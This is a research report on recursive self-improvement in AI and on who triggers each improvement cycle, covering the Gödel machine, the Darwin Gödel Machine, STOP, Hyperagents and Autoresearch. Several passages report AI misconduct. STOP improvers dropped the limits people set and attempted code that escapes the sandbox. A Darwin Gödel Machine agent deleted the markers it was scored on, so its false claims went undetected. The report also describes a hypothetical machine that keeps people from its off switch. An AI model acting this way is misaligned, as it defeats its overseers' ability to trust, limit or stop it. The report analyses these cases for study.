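# Recursive self-improvement in AI and who starts each improvement cycle

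## What an improvement cycle is and what it means to start one

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps create a better AI system, which then contributes more to the next round. The idea dates from the 1960s, when no machine could do this. Some systems can now do parts of it: programs that rewrite their own instructions, language models that learn from text they generated, and software that runs experiments on how to train other software. Research on these systems has grown quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collects 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them from 2026.

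This report covers who starts each cycle of recursive self-improvement. Much of the debate concerns the broader question of how far and how fast the process could go. A person could start each cycle, the system could start it under a standing instruction that a person gave once, or the system could start it on its own initiative. The answer depends on what a cycle is, what counts as starting one, and what "self" refers to in "self-improvement".

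### Good's argument and the seed AI

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, set out the argument in 1965. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the core of it. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", a line also quoted in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

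Most of this is a matter of definition, but the explosion needs an extra premise, that improvements do not become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. If capability x grows in proportion to itself, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays fixed. If the growth rate also rises with x, as in dx/dt = kx², growth is hyperbolic and x(t) = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), which reaches infinity at the finite time 1/(kx₀). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report largely by Google DeepMind researchers, treats hyperbolic growth as possible for AI that speeds up AI research. It calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, however, because frictions in finite systems usually bend such curves into an S shape long before any singularity. Nobody knows where those frictions begin for AI research.

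Good's argument has another gap, which matters more to the question of how an improvement cycle starts. A machine that can design a better machine will not begin designing one until something sets it the task.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", proposed the idea of a seed AI, a first system that people build to improve itself. People start the process, and the program does the rest. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to his work of 2001 and 2007 and says its distinctive feature is that the system increases its capacity to improve, not just its skill at some task. The strictest mathematical form of the idea is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial.

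### One cycle, step by step

Most present AI systems are built around a *model*, a large neural network that usually takes in text and produces text. Its *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what it produces. A *training run* is the long computation that sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps. *Reinforcement learning* is a kind of training in which the model attempts a task, a rule scores the attempt, and the computation adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

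An *agent* is a model that uses tools in a loop. It reads a file or a test result, chooses an action, receives the outcome, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. The *harness* is everything around the model that makes this possible, including prompts, tools, memory and code. Because a harness is made of text and code, an agent can edit it, and Chen, Wang and Qu consider this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. The *scorer* is whatever decides whether a proposed change counts as an improvement. It may be a test suite, a proof checker, a second model acting as judge, or a person.

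Suppose an agent repairs faulty Python programs. An engineer has collected 50 such programs, and the agent repairs 20 of them with its current harness. She writes an *outer loop*, a short program that repeatedly calls the agent, tests its output and chooses what to build on. Then she types the command that runs the loop.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) divides a cycle into finding a weakness, proposing a change, evaluating the change and incorporating it, and the example follows that order. The outer loop gives the agent the records of its 30 failures. The agent finds that it often submits a repair without running the repaired program, so it edits its own harness, adding a line to the prompt and a small tool that runs the program before submission. The outer loop then tests the edited agent on the same 50 programs. The agent repairs 23, up from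 20, so the outer loop replaces the old harness with the new one, which completes the cycle. If the score had been lower, the outer loop would have deleted the edit. The weights do not change during this cycle. A cycle that changed them would need a training run and far more computing power, but the order of steps would be much the same.

By the test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the example is *recursive* if a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about. It does, because the agent that repairs programs also writes the edits and uses the same harness for both jobs. Its new habit of running code before submitting it carries over into the next round of editing. If a separate, unchanging program had written all the edits, the improvement would have been repeated but not recursive.

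### Six decisions, and two kinds of start

The outer loop saves the new harness and immediately calls the agent again. By morning it has completed 200 cycles, most of them while the engineer slept. It would be odd to say that she started the 150th cycle in the same way she started the first.

Her typed command was the *first start*, the act that began the series. The other 199 cycles began with *later starts*, which a program performed under her *standing instruction*, an order given once that lets cycles keep starting without any new human decision. In other systems, a person might approve each round, a timer might begin one every night, or the agent might call the script when it judged that a new round was due. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) lists the update schedule among the design choices for such systems, along with what gets updated and how feedback selects the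 updates. A designer has therefore often decided in advance when a cycle begins.

Starting a cycle is also only one of the decisions that a person or a system has to make. Six decisions provide a basis for comparing cases. The list is a working tool and does not come from a published standard.

| Decision | What it settles | In the overnight example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the improvement is for | The engineer: repair more programs |
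| Scorer | What counts as better | The engineer: repairs out of her 50 programs |
| Resources | Computing time, money, access | The engineer: one machine for one night |
| Start | What begins a cycle | The engineer for the first, the outer loop for the rest |
| Acceptance | Whether a change stays | The outer loop, by comparing two numbers |
| Stopping | What ends the series | The engineer at any time, or the outer loop at cycle 200 |

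The agent does nearly all the inventive work but makes none of the six decisions, unless choosing which weakness to address counts as setting a small part of the goal.

A person can also make some of these decisions and not others. In one laboratory, a timer might start a cycle every night, and a researcher might read each proposed change in the morning and reject most of them. In another, someone might press a button to start every cycle but never look at what the outer loop saved. People start more of the cycles in the second laboratory, but they arguably have less control.

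A person may have ordered or permitted an improvement cycle even when no person starts it directly. A script that begins cycle 150 is carrying out an instruction. An agent with permission to begin a cycle when it judges one useful has some control over the timing but is still acting under an instruction. An agent that begins a series of cycles that no instruction covers has made the first start itself, and this is the only case in which no human has a part in the start.

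### Three versions of the claim that a human must start the loop

The claim that a human must start or configure self-improving loops can mean at least three things, and different evidence is relevant to each.

The claim that people start every improvement cycle may mean that every loop has a human origin. Somebody wrote the outer loop, bought the computers and trained the original model. One can confirm this for any existing system by tracing its records back far enough, and it is hard to think of a discovery that would refute it, since even a loop that an agent set up unasked would run on machines that people built. But this tells us little, because it would be equally true of an engineer's overnight run and of a system that had operated without human direction for years. The claim is more informative if "origin" means an identifiable act by which someone intended to start this particular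 series of cycles. Logs showing an agent setting up improvement cycles in the middle of an unrelated task would then count against it.

It may instead be a claim about the present, that today's systems do not begin cycles on their own. Der Spiegel (2026) reports a similar view from a researcher named Yang. He argues that a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would break that goal into smaller tasks by itself. He says today's models cannot do this, and humans still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. He adds that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results. The first point concerns the goal and the second concerns the scorer and acceptance, so neither is about the decision to start a cycle. Even the truly self-learning system Yang describes would start only after a human gave it the instruction.

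The present-day claim is false for later starts if "on their own" means only that no person acts, because any outer loop begins cycles without anyone acting. Whether it holds for first starts is an empirical question. Answering it would take a record of what triggered each series of cycles, and observations of what agents do when nobody has asked them to improve anything. Such records are scarce for the leading AI companies, where they matter most. Chen, Wang and Qu point out that practice inside these companies is visible only through what the companies publish. Any answer also needs a date, since it describes particular systems at a particular time.

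Finally, it may be a recommendation that people ought to start each cycle themselves. Logs cannot establish that, though facts bear on it. If harmful changes get through mainly because nobody reviews them before the outer loop saves them, the remedy is to have a person approve changes before they are saved, and a rule about who starts the cycle would not address the problem. If the harm comes from runs that nobody knew were under way, a rule about who starts them is appropriate, since nobody can review or stop a run they don't know about. It also matters how much waiting for a person slows the work, and whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for a cycle that no person started.

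### What "self" refers to

In the narrowest sense, the "self" in recursive self-improvement is a single program that changes its own workings. More broadly, it can mean a family of models in which today's model helps build its successor. In the broadest sense, it is a whole company, including its staff, computers and models.

The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes two senses of the term. In the "hard" sense, an AI produces a new version of itself with the same memories and goals but a more efficient design. In the "easy" sense, AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs. Good's argument needs only the easy sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes his idea as a feedback process in the development of technology, which may involve many agents, people and automatic evaluators and doesn't require a program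 to rewrite its own code.

Genewein and colleagues interpret the "self" in self-improvement structurally. For them, the process is recursive because it forms a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research, and the research produces faster, more capable or more numerous AI systems that speed it up further. This does not require one entity to persist from round to round. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) takes a broader view and models an entire research and development system, including human researchers.

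Salvaggio, writing in November 2026, objects that such talk gives too little attention to what the self is. An improvement loop needs something to generate a signal and something to change that signal, and in his view a model cannot currently generate signals of the same quality across the layers of its own architecture. Agents today are also many copies of the same trained model. Salvaggio argues that in a closed loop they would converge on similar tasks, much as a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker produces a howl. He grants that models have improved a great deal on work whose answers a computer can check, such as code, but denies that this shows progress in the other abilities that self-improvement would need.

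The objection is strongest against the narrow reading, where a sealed program must supply its own variety and its own standard of success. It is weaker against the wide reading, where a company keeps bringing in new data, problems and people. But if the self includes the staff, "the system started its own cycle" is true whenever an employee types a command, so the claim gives no information about what the AI did. Determining who starts a cycle therefore requires treating only the software as the self and the people as outside it, even when the improvement belongs to the company as a whole.

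### Two ways of classifying the loops

Chen, Wang and Qu sort the literature along two axes, one of which is what the system improves. In 393 papers, the system improves its behaviour in use, which covers answers, memory and harness. In 340 it improves the model through a training phase, in 318 the evaluator that defines "better", and in 139 AI research itself. Another 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The counts are approximate because the sorting relied on keyword rules and a single annotator.

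The other axis is how far the loop is closed. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, the signal comes automatically, while people audit outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies changes without human review. Nearly all the surveyed work has a human on the loop and is what the survey calls bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement would also change the criteria or the mechanism of improvement, and the survey places few systems near it.

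Of the six decisions, this second axis tracks the scorer and acceptance, but not the start. The engineer's overnight run and a run that an agent began unasked would fall in the same cell if both had the same scorer and the same degree of review. The axes also don't cover the goal, since the survey states that both take the objective as given.

*The Last AI Built by Humans* (Yi Duan and colleagues, September 2026) uses a ladder of five levels, which *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, describes as running from executing improvements to improving the improvement process itself. The robot skills paper places its own system on the first three levels, makes no claim to the fifth, and calls a gain self-improvement only where a control run provides a baseline. A system on the top level could still be working under a human's standing instruction, because it can improve the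 improvement process without being the one that decides to start it.

### Autonomy and effectiveness

A loop that runs without people may achieve nothing. In the overnight example, if each repair succeeded independently with a probability of 40%, the agent's score out of 50 would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 between runs, so a rise from 20 to 23 could be luck. If the outer loop tried twenty edits that had no effect, the best of them would still score about 26 on average, and the outer loop would save that edit as an improvement.

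Real loops have gone wrong in related ways. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's outputs, while their accuracy, measured against hidden answers, did not change. The paper also cites a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the target task.

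STOP, a 2024 program by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, allows a cleaner comparison because different models were tested in the same loop. Its improver rewrites other programs to raise their scores, then rewrites its own code. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose over successive rounds when GPT-4 did the rewriting and fell with weaker models. *Dalek* also cites tests in which automatic harness editing, given the same feedback and computing budget, did not consistently beat simply letting the model spend more computation on each answer.

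Showing that a system has become better at *improving* is harder than showing that it has become better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) puts changing the improvement process and showing that the change helped on separate levels of its scale. L2 is a revision of the process that persists and governs later updates, and L3 is evidence under controlled conditions that the revised process works better. The paper records human involvement separately from both levels. What Chen, Zhu and Zheng call a swap test checks L3 directly. In the overnight example, the engineer would have the agent from before cycle 1 and the agent from after cycle 200 each improve the original harness with the same budget, then compare the resulting harnesses on programs that neither agent had seen.

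Few researchers have done this. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported some related comparison, and 4 compared an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting points at a matched budget. Only 22% of the 90 studies reported two or more reruns of the whole loop, and in a random sample coded by a human, the figure was 14%. Because these numbers cover only what the papers report, they show that most claims about better improvers remain poorly tested, not that the loops fail.

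The separation also holds in the other direction, because adding people can make a loop work better. Chen, Wang and Qu describe how researchers largely gave up on models that criticise their own reasoning unaided, because without outside feedback the criticism often failed to help and sometimes made answers worse. The more reliable systems that replaced them use test results or other external signals as checks, with humans auditing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* allows for the same possibility across a whole laboratory, where the feedback from AI to AI research can be nearly complete while many people still take part, provided they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. A laboratory in which people began and approved every round could still improve its models quickly.

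## The Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine

The agent in the overnight example could edit its harness but had no access to the outer loop that started each cycle. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, could also rewrite the program that looks for improvements. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents the design as a way to create better problem-solving programs without people. A person would start the machine once, and it would carry out every later cycle by itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers built and ran in 2025, has a similar aim but tests its changes instead of proving that they are improvements. Its agents have no control over when a cycle begins.

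### The initial program and its goal

A person loads an initial program, p(1), onto a computer. One part of p(1), which can be mediocre, deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot. The other part, a *proof searcher*, runs at the same time and looks for changes to the program that would provably help.

To prove anything, the searcher needs *axioms*, statements that it can use without proving them. The person writes these into p(1) as well. The axioms describe how each hardware instruction changes memory, what memory holds at the start, and whatever the designer knows about the environment. They also include the usual rules of arithmetic and probability. Because p(1) is in memory at the start, the axioms also describe p(1), including the searcher. Schmidhuber points out that this self-description is possible because a program can contain the means to print its own text.

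The remaining axioms state the goal as a *utility function*, u, which assigns a number to each situation. A typical choice is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward at the present time step, and T is the machine's last time step. E is the probability-weighted average over the futures that the axioms allow. A designer could choose a different function, such as one that favours the best worst-case result. *2006* (2007), an essay on the history of AI that summarises the design, calls the utility function "user-defined".

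### The proof that triggers a rewrite

The searcher works through a long series of small programs that write proofs. Each of them can also propose a piece of code called *switchprog*, which would rewrite some or all of the machine's program. A checking instruction then tests whether the last line of the proof is a *target theorem*, which has this form:

u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁) ]

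The *switchbit* is a single bit in memory. If it is 1 at time t₁, switchprog takes control; otherwise the present program continues. The theorem therefore states that making the rewrite at t₁ has higher expected utility than leaving the program alone. The machine sets the bit to 1 and runs switchprog if and only if the searcher proves this before t₁ has passed.

Suppose switchprog would double the speed of one routine in the searcher. The searcher only has to show that the left side of the inequality is larger, without calculating the utility on either side. This may be easy, since a few steps of editing would save time for the rest of the machine's lifetime.

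Leaving the program alone means continuing the search, so the utility of leaving it alone includes any better rewrite the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber derives a *global optimality theorem* from this, which states that if the axioms are consistent, making a rewrite that passes the test has higher utility than waiting for an alternative. The proof must also cover the further rewrites the new program would make, so a change that helped at first and did damage later would fail. But if the axioms described the environment wrongly, the machine could produce a valid proof in favour of a harmful change.

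A rewrite can alter nearly everything, including the searcher, the axioms and even the utility function, except for a few items reserved by the hardware, such as the clock. However, the machine must first prove that a new utility function is better by the standard of the old one, so it could not adopt a bogus goal merely because that goal promised large, easy rewards.

### What a human first start leaves open

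In a Gödel machine, one improvement cycle consists of proposing a switchprog, looking for a proof in its favour, and running it or moving on. A person starts the first cycle by loading p(1) and switching on the computer. After that, the searcher keeps working, and a rewrite happens whenever it finds a suitable proof, without a schedule or a request for approval. The cycles can therefore continue indefinitely without people, limited only by what a computer can calculate, what the axioms can prove, and the machine's lifetime.

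The person who wrote p(1) authorised all the later cycles, because p(1) is a standing instruction, in the sense used so far, that produces them. One might say she therefore started those cycles too, but she could not have predicted when the rewrites would come or what they would contain. Schmidhuber notes that people usually do not know in advance whether a given program has a provably good improvement.

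The engineer's outer loop is also still exactly as she wrote it when it starts cycle 150. By then, a Gödel machine might have replaced every line of its original program, including the lines that start a cycle. In that case, the original programmer would be connected to the machine's goal only through a chain of utility functions, each of which passed the test set by the one before, and would not have written the rule that now starts each cycle.

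The machine could also decide for itself how to use its resources and when to stop improving itself. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a 100-year life proves that it should spend ten years building faster hardware. If the best policy in its environment is to repeat one rewarding action forever, the machine may delete its proof searcher, which would end the improvement cycles.

In another of his examples, a robot earns reward in proportion to how long it lasts, so maximising reward means maximising its expected lifetime. If such a machine's axioms described an off switch, it seems the machine could find a proof in favour of keeping people away from the switch. A designer who wanted to be able to stop the machine would have to provide for that in the utility function or the hardware.

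### Why the design has remained theoretical

Some of the obstacles are logical. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore some helpful changes because it cannot prove that they help. Schmidhuber accepts this limit and argues that people are no better off, since they could not prove the value of those changes either.

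The time the search takes is a more immediate problem. The searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of its time in proportion to a probability P, which falls exponentially with the program's length. If a program needs f steps to produce the right proof, the searcher finds that proof within about f/P steps. Suppose the program consists of 30 instructions from a vocabulary of ten. Then 1/P is 10³⁰, and a computer that performs a billion steps a second could need more than 30 trillion years even if f were 1. The machine can make its searcher faster only after the slow searcher has found the first proof. Schmidhuber ends by asking which useful theorems a designer should supply as extra axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them.

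It is also hard to write axioms that imply anything useful about a modern AI system. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use the example of giving a coding agent another tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. They conclude that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove whether such a change will help. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) likewise says that a feasible version of the Gödel machine was out of reach until capable language-model agents arrived.

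*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that the practical designs that followed the Gödel machine all replace its proof with statistical estimates or test scores. This makes them possible to run, but they lose the guarantee that a change is an improvement.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with a single coding agent, made up of a language model with fixed weights and a small harness that provides two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The researchers wanted a simple starting point so that any improvement would be easy to see. An outer loop then repeats the following steps.

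1. **Choose a parent.** The loop keeps an *archive* of working agents and picks one to modify. Agents with high scores are more likely to be picked, as are agents with few working descendants.
2. **Find a weakness.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that it failed. It then describes one general improvement in the form of a request to a software engineer.
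3. **Edit.** The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Test.** The child attempts tasks from a coding benchmark, ten at first and more if it does well.
5. **Keep or discard.** The child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. Its score does not have to be higher than its parent's.

In the first step, a potential parent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and has n working children gets a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n). With no children, an agent that scores 50% has a weight of 0.5 and one that scores 20% has a weight of about 0.047, so the loop is roughly ten times as likely to choose the stronger agent. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as the weaker agent's.

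The archive matters because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. In the main experiment, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A loop that accepted only improvements would have discarded both.

The agent can edit its own code, including its prompts, tools and workflow, but not the archive rules, the choice of parents, the benchmark or the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues left the archive and parent selection fixed because evolving them too could have required far more computation. The instructions given to o1 were also fixed. The paper's appendix makes clear that o1 analysed the parent's failures, although the main text describes the parent as doing this itself.

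### What the experiments found

The researchers ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests agents on fixing real problems in Python software, and Polyglot tests them on writing solutions in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the score rose from 20.0% for the first agent to 50.0% for the best one. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the run, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is the better estimate because the run selected agents for their performance on the 50 tasks.

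Three comparisons show which parts of the design mattered. In the first, the original agent wrote all the edits, so improved agents never helped make the next ones. In the second, the system kept only the latest working agent. In the third, it kept an archive but always chose the highest scorer as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
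| Original agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

On SWE-bench, 19 of the 30 points gained did not require recursion, because the original agent could achieve them by editing other agents. The remaining 11 points are the evidence that better agents also made better edits. That evidence is weaker than it looks, since a SWE-bench run of the full system cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while a run of either of the first two comparison versions cost about $10,000. The researchers ran the full system three times on Polyglot, with an average score of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gain does not appear to be due to chance.

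The improvements also carried over to some other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5% on SWE-bench with the harness that the system had developed using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against 19.0% with the original harness, and o3-mini scored 33.0%, against 23.0%. The harness developed on Polyglot with o3-mini transferred much less well. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. The paper counts these results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot gains of just over one point provide little support for that.

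### From STOP to Hyperagents

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) had already used a language model to edit the program that makes the edits. It began with an *improver*, a program that prompts a language model for better versions of some code and returns the version with the highest score. STOP then ran the improver on its own code. The improver after round t is Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L), where L is the language model and û is the average score that an improver achieves on a set of other tasks. People set the number of rounds in advance.

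In this design, the old improver selects its replacement, and the outer loop installs whatever it returns. A faulty improver can therefore pass on its faults. Scores fell with the weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, and only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs produced a gain of at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often proposed sensible ideas but implemented them badly. Some of its improvers returned the original code, which ended any progress. The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine gives some protection against this because the loop can go back to an older agent.

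STOP also showed that a human limit on resources can fail if it is part of the editable code. The researchers first wrote the limits on model calls into the improver's prompt, but later versions often dropped them as a simplification. Where the surrounding program did not strictly enforce the limits, improvers that exceeded them scored better, so the process selected them. The researchers also asked GPT-4 for 10,000 revisions of the improver, and 0.42% included code to run programs outside the *sandbox*, a restricted environment meant to contain them. An explicit warning did not reduce the rate.

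*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the two papers share a lead author, Jenny Zhang. The earlier system relied on the fact that editing an agent is a coding task, so an agent that got better at coding would also get better at editing itself. This would not hold for an agent that learned to write poetry. A *hyperagent* therefore combines a *task agent*, which does the work, and a *meta agent*, which proposes and makes the changes, in one program that the meta agent can edit. This removes the earlier system's fixed step in which o1 decided what to improve.

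On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. They also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, where the older system performed poorly without customisation. The meta agents added features such as a lasting memory and a record of past performance. When the researchers moved hyperagents from those two fields to grading mathematics, the transferred meta agent accounted for nearly all the benefit. This is better evidence than a rising task score that the hyperagents had become better at improving.

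The agent could not change the outer loop in the main experiments. People chose the number of iterations, the tests and the rule for selecting parents, although an appendix reports preliminary attempts to automate parent selection. Each meta agent received the number of iterations left but could not add more. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

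Other projects let the loop change different parts of the system. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which changes the evaluators along with the agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that Live-SWE-Agent edits its own tools while working on a software problem. This gives the agent more control over when an edit happens than a loop with a fixed number of rounds does, though the edit still happens within a task that someone assigned.

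### Harness editing and extra computation

Harness editing can raise an agent's score without making the agent use its model more efficiently. A simpler way to raise scores is *test-time scaling*, in which the model uses more computation on each problem, for example by making several attempts and picking the best.

Part of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain may have come from using more computation on each task. The changes it found included making several attempts at a task and using another model to choose between the results, a form of test-time scaling. Its better agents also cost more to run than the first one. None of the comparison versions gave the original agent the same extra computation, so the experiments cannot show how much of the gain came from that alone.

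Some of the gain probably came from better design. One edit replaced a tool that overwrote whole files with one that changed a specific piece of text, and the benefit of that edit does not depend on repeated attempts. Zhang and colleagues also report that some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. Still, anyone deciding whether to pay for 80 cycles would want to know what the same $22,000 could achieve without them.

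### The six decisions in both machines

| Decision | Gödel machine | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A person writes the first utility function, and the machine can replace it if the old one provably favours the new one | The researchers aim for better coding, and o1 chooses the feature for each edit |
| Scorer | The proof check, under axioms that a person wrote and the machine can change | The researchers' choice of benchmark |
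| Resources | A person provides the first computer, and the machine can build more hardware if it proves that worthwhile | The researchers set the budget, the time limits and the 80 iterations |
| Start | A person once, then the machine whenever it finds a proof | The researchers once per run, then the outer loop |
| Acceptance | The machine, when it proves a target theorem | The outer loop, if the child runs and can still edit code |
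| Stopping | The end of its life, the machine itself, or whoever controls the hardware | The outer loop after 80 iterations, or the researchers earlier |

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the more limited of the two in every row. Its agents write the code, but an outside program starts each cycle and determines whether the result becomes part of the system. *Dalek* describes this as the usual arrangement for agents that write code, where a loader, a deployment script or an operator makes that decision.

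The researchers' control over the scorer was less secure than the table suggests. In a separate experiment, they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. The scoring program detected these claims using markers that the agent's code inserted whenever it really used a tool. The researchers hid the scoring program from the agents and told them not to change the markers. One agent reached a perfect score after only two modifications in its line of descent, because it had removed the code that recorded the markers. The false claims continued, but the scoring program could no longer detect them.

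## Autoresearch and AlphaEvolve: repeated experiments against a score that people set

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine edited their own harness. In a simpler arrangement, the agent edits something else, such as the script that trains a separate model, and keeps the edits that raise a score. Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in March 2026, works this way. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies a similar procedure to almost any program that a computer can score, including one used in training Google's Gemini models. In both, people decide beforehand how to score the results, and the software then runs hundreds or thousands of experiments without their input.

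### The instruction file and one cycle of autoresearch

Autoresearch has three main files. The first, prepare.py, fetches the training text and contains the evaluation code, and the agent is told not to change it. The second, train.py, builds and trains a small language model. The agent may change anything in this file, from the model's architecture to the *optimizer*, the rule for adjusting the model's weights based on its errors. The third, program.md, is a page of instructions in plain English. Verdent, a software company, describes program.md in its guide to the system as the human's entire contribution while the system runs.

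Every training run lasts five minutes, not counting the time the program takes to start. The evaluation code then measures how well the new model predicts text that it has not seen:

bits per byte = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th piece of the text, based on what came before it, and N is the length of the text in bytes. A lower score is better. A model that guessed evenly among the 256 possible values of a byte would score 8. As Garry's List explains in an article on the launch, the score doesn't depend on the size of the model's vocabulary, so the agent can compare quite different architectures fairly.

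The time limit also affects which improvements the agent finds. An edit that made the model much larger would probably worsen the score, because a larger model trains on less text in five minutes, even if the same edit would improve the score after a week of training.

In *karpathy/autoresearch*, Low describes the steps of a cycle. The agent reviews earlier changes, edits train.py to test an idea, runs it and reads the score, where lower is better. Suppose the current script scores 0.998 and the agent raises the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model's weights. If the new score is 0.995, the agent saves the edit and builds on it. If it is 1.001, the agent restores the old script. When a run crashes, the agent tries a few repairs and then gives up on the idea.

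The score isn't the only basis for keeping a change. According to Verdent, Karpathy also tells the agent that a tiny gain isn't worth keeping if it makes the code ugly, and that deleting code without losing performance is always a win. The agent itself judges what is ugly.

Karpathy then makes program.md a standing instruction by telling the agent, in capital letters, never to stop, and he forbids it to ask the human for permission to continue. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, mentions a stopping criterion among the instructions. This is hard to reconcile with Karpathy's order, but it may refer to the limit on each run.

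In Autoresearch, the agent that thinks of an edit also decides whether to keep it and starts the next cycle, because a person asked it to in writing. There is no separate outer loop like the one in the engineer's overnight example. This makes the system very easy to set up, but it also makes the person's control over the start of later cycles depend on the agent reading the instruction correctly and following it for days.

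### What autoresearch found

In the example Karpathy published at launch, the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 of the changes. He then ran autoresearch for about two days on nanochat, his own small language-model project. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent tried roughly 700 changes to a 12-layer model, and about 20 of them lowered its prediction error. Those changes also worked on a 24-layer model. Together, they cut the time needed to train a model to the quality of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a reduction of 11%. Kahn gives the same percentage, and Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the same times.

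The result on the larger model is stronger evidence that the changes help than the 20 successes on the smaller one. With 700 attempts, some edits will look good by luck, but those edits shouldn't make another model train faster. Karpathy himself applied the changes to the larger model and measured their effect.

He also started the next round, by rewriting program.md to send the agent to modded-nanogpt, a public project in which people compete to train a small model quickly. The agent had some say in what to borrow from the project. It came back with more tuning and several changes to the architecture, some of which helped, and the training time fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65.

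Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, methods that companies have used for years to search automatically for good model designs and settings. According to Kahn, AutoML generally picks its changes through random variation or an evolutionary algorithm, whereas an agent can read research papers and form a hypothesis. Karpathy answered that the older searches were useless by comparison. The reported results don't show whether he is right, because nobody ran an AutoML system on nanochat for the same two days.

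Autoresearch is also not recursive by the test applied to the overnight example. As Kahn points out, the agent works on a different and much smaller model than the one it runs on. After experiment 700, the agent had the same weights and harness as before experiment 1, so its successful experiments had not made it a better researcher. Karpathy expects the large AI companies to adopt the method. He imagines swarms of agents tuning small models, with the best ideas tried on larger ones and people contributing "on the edges". He concedes this would be far more complicated at their scale than with his 630-line training script.

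### When a standing instruction is not enough

According to Schmid, Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, scaled the same loop to 10,000 trials and beat the human baseline. The company's own account, *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), supports both claims but describes much more human involvement than Schmid's summary implies.

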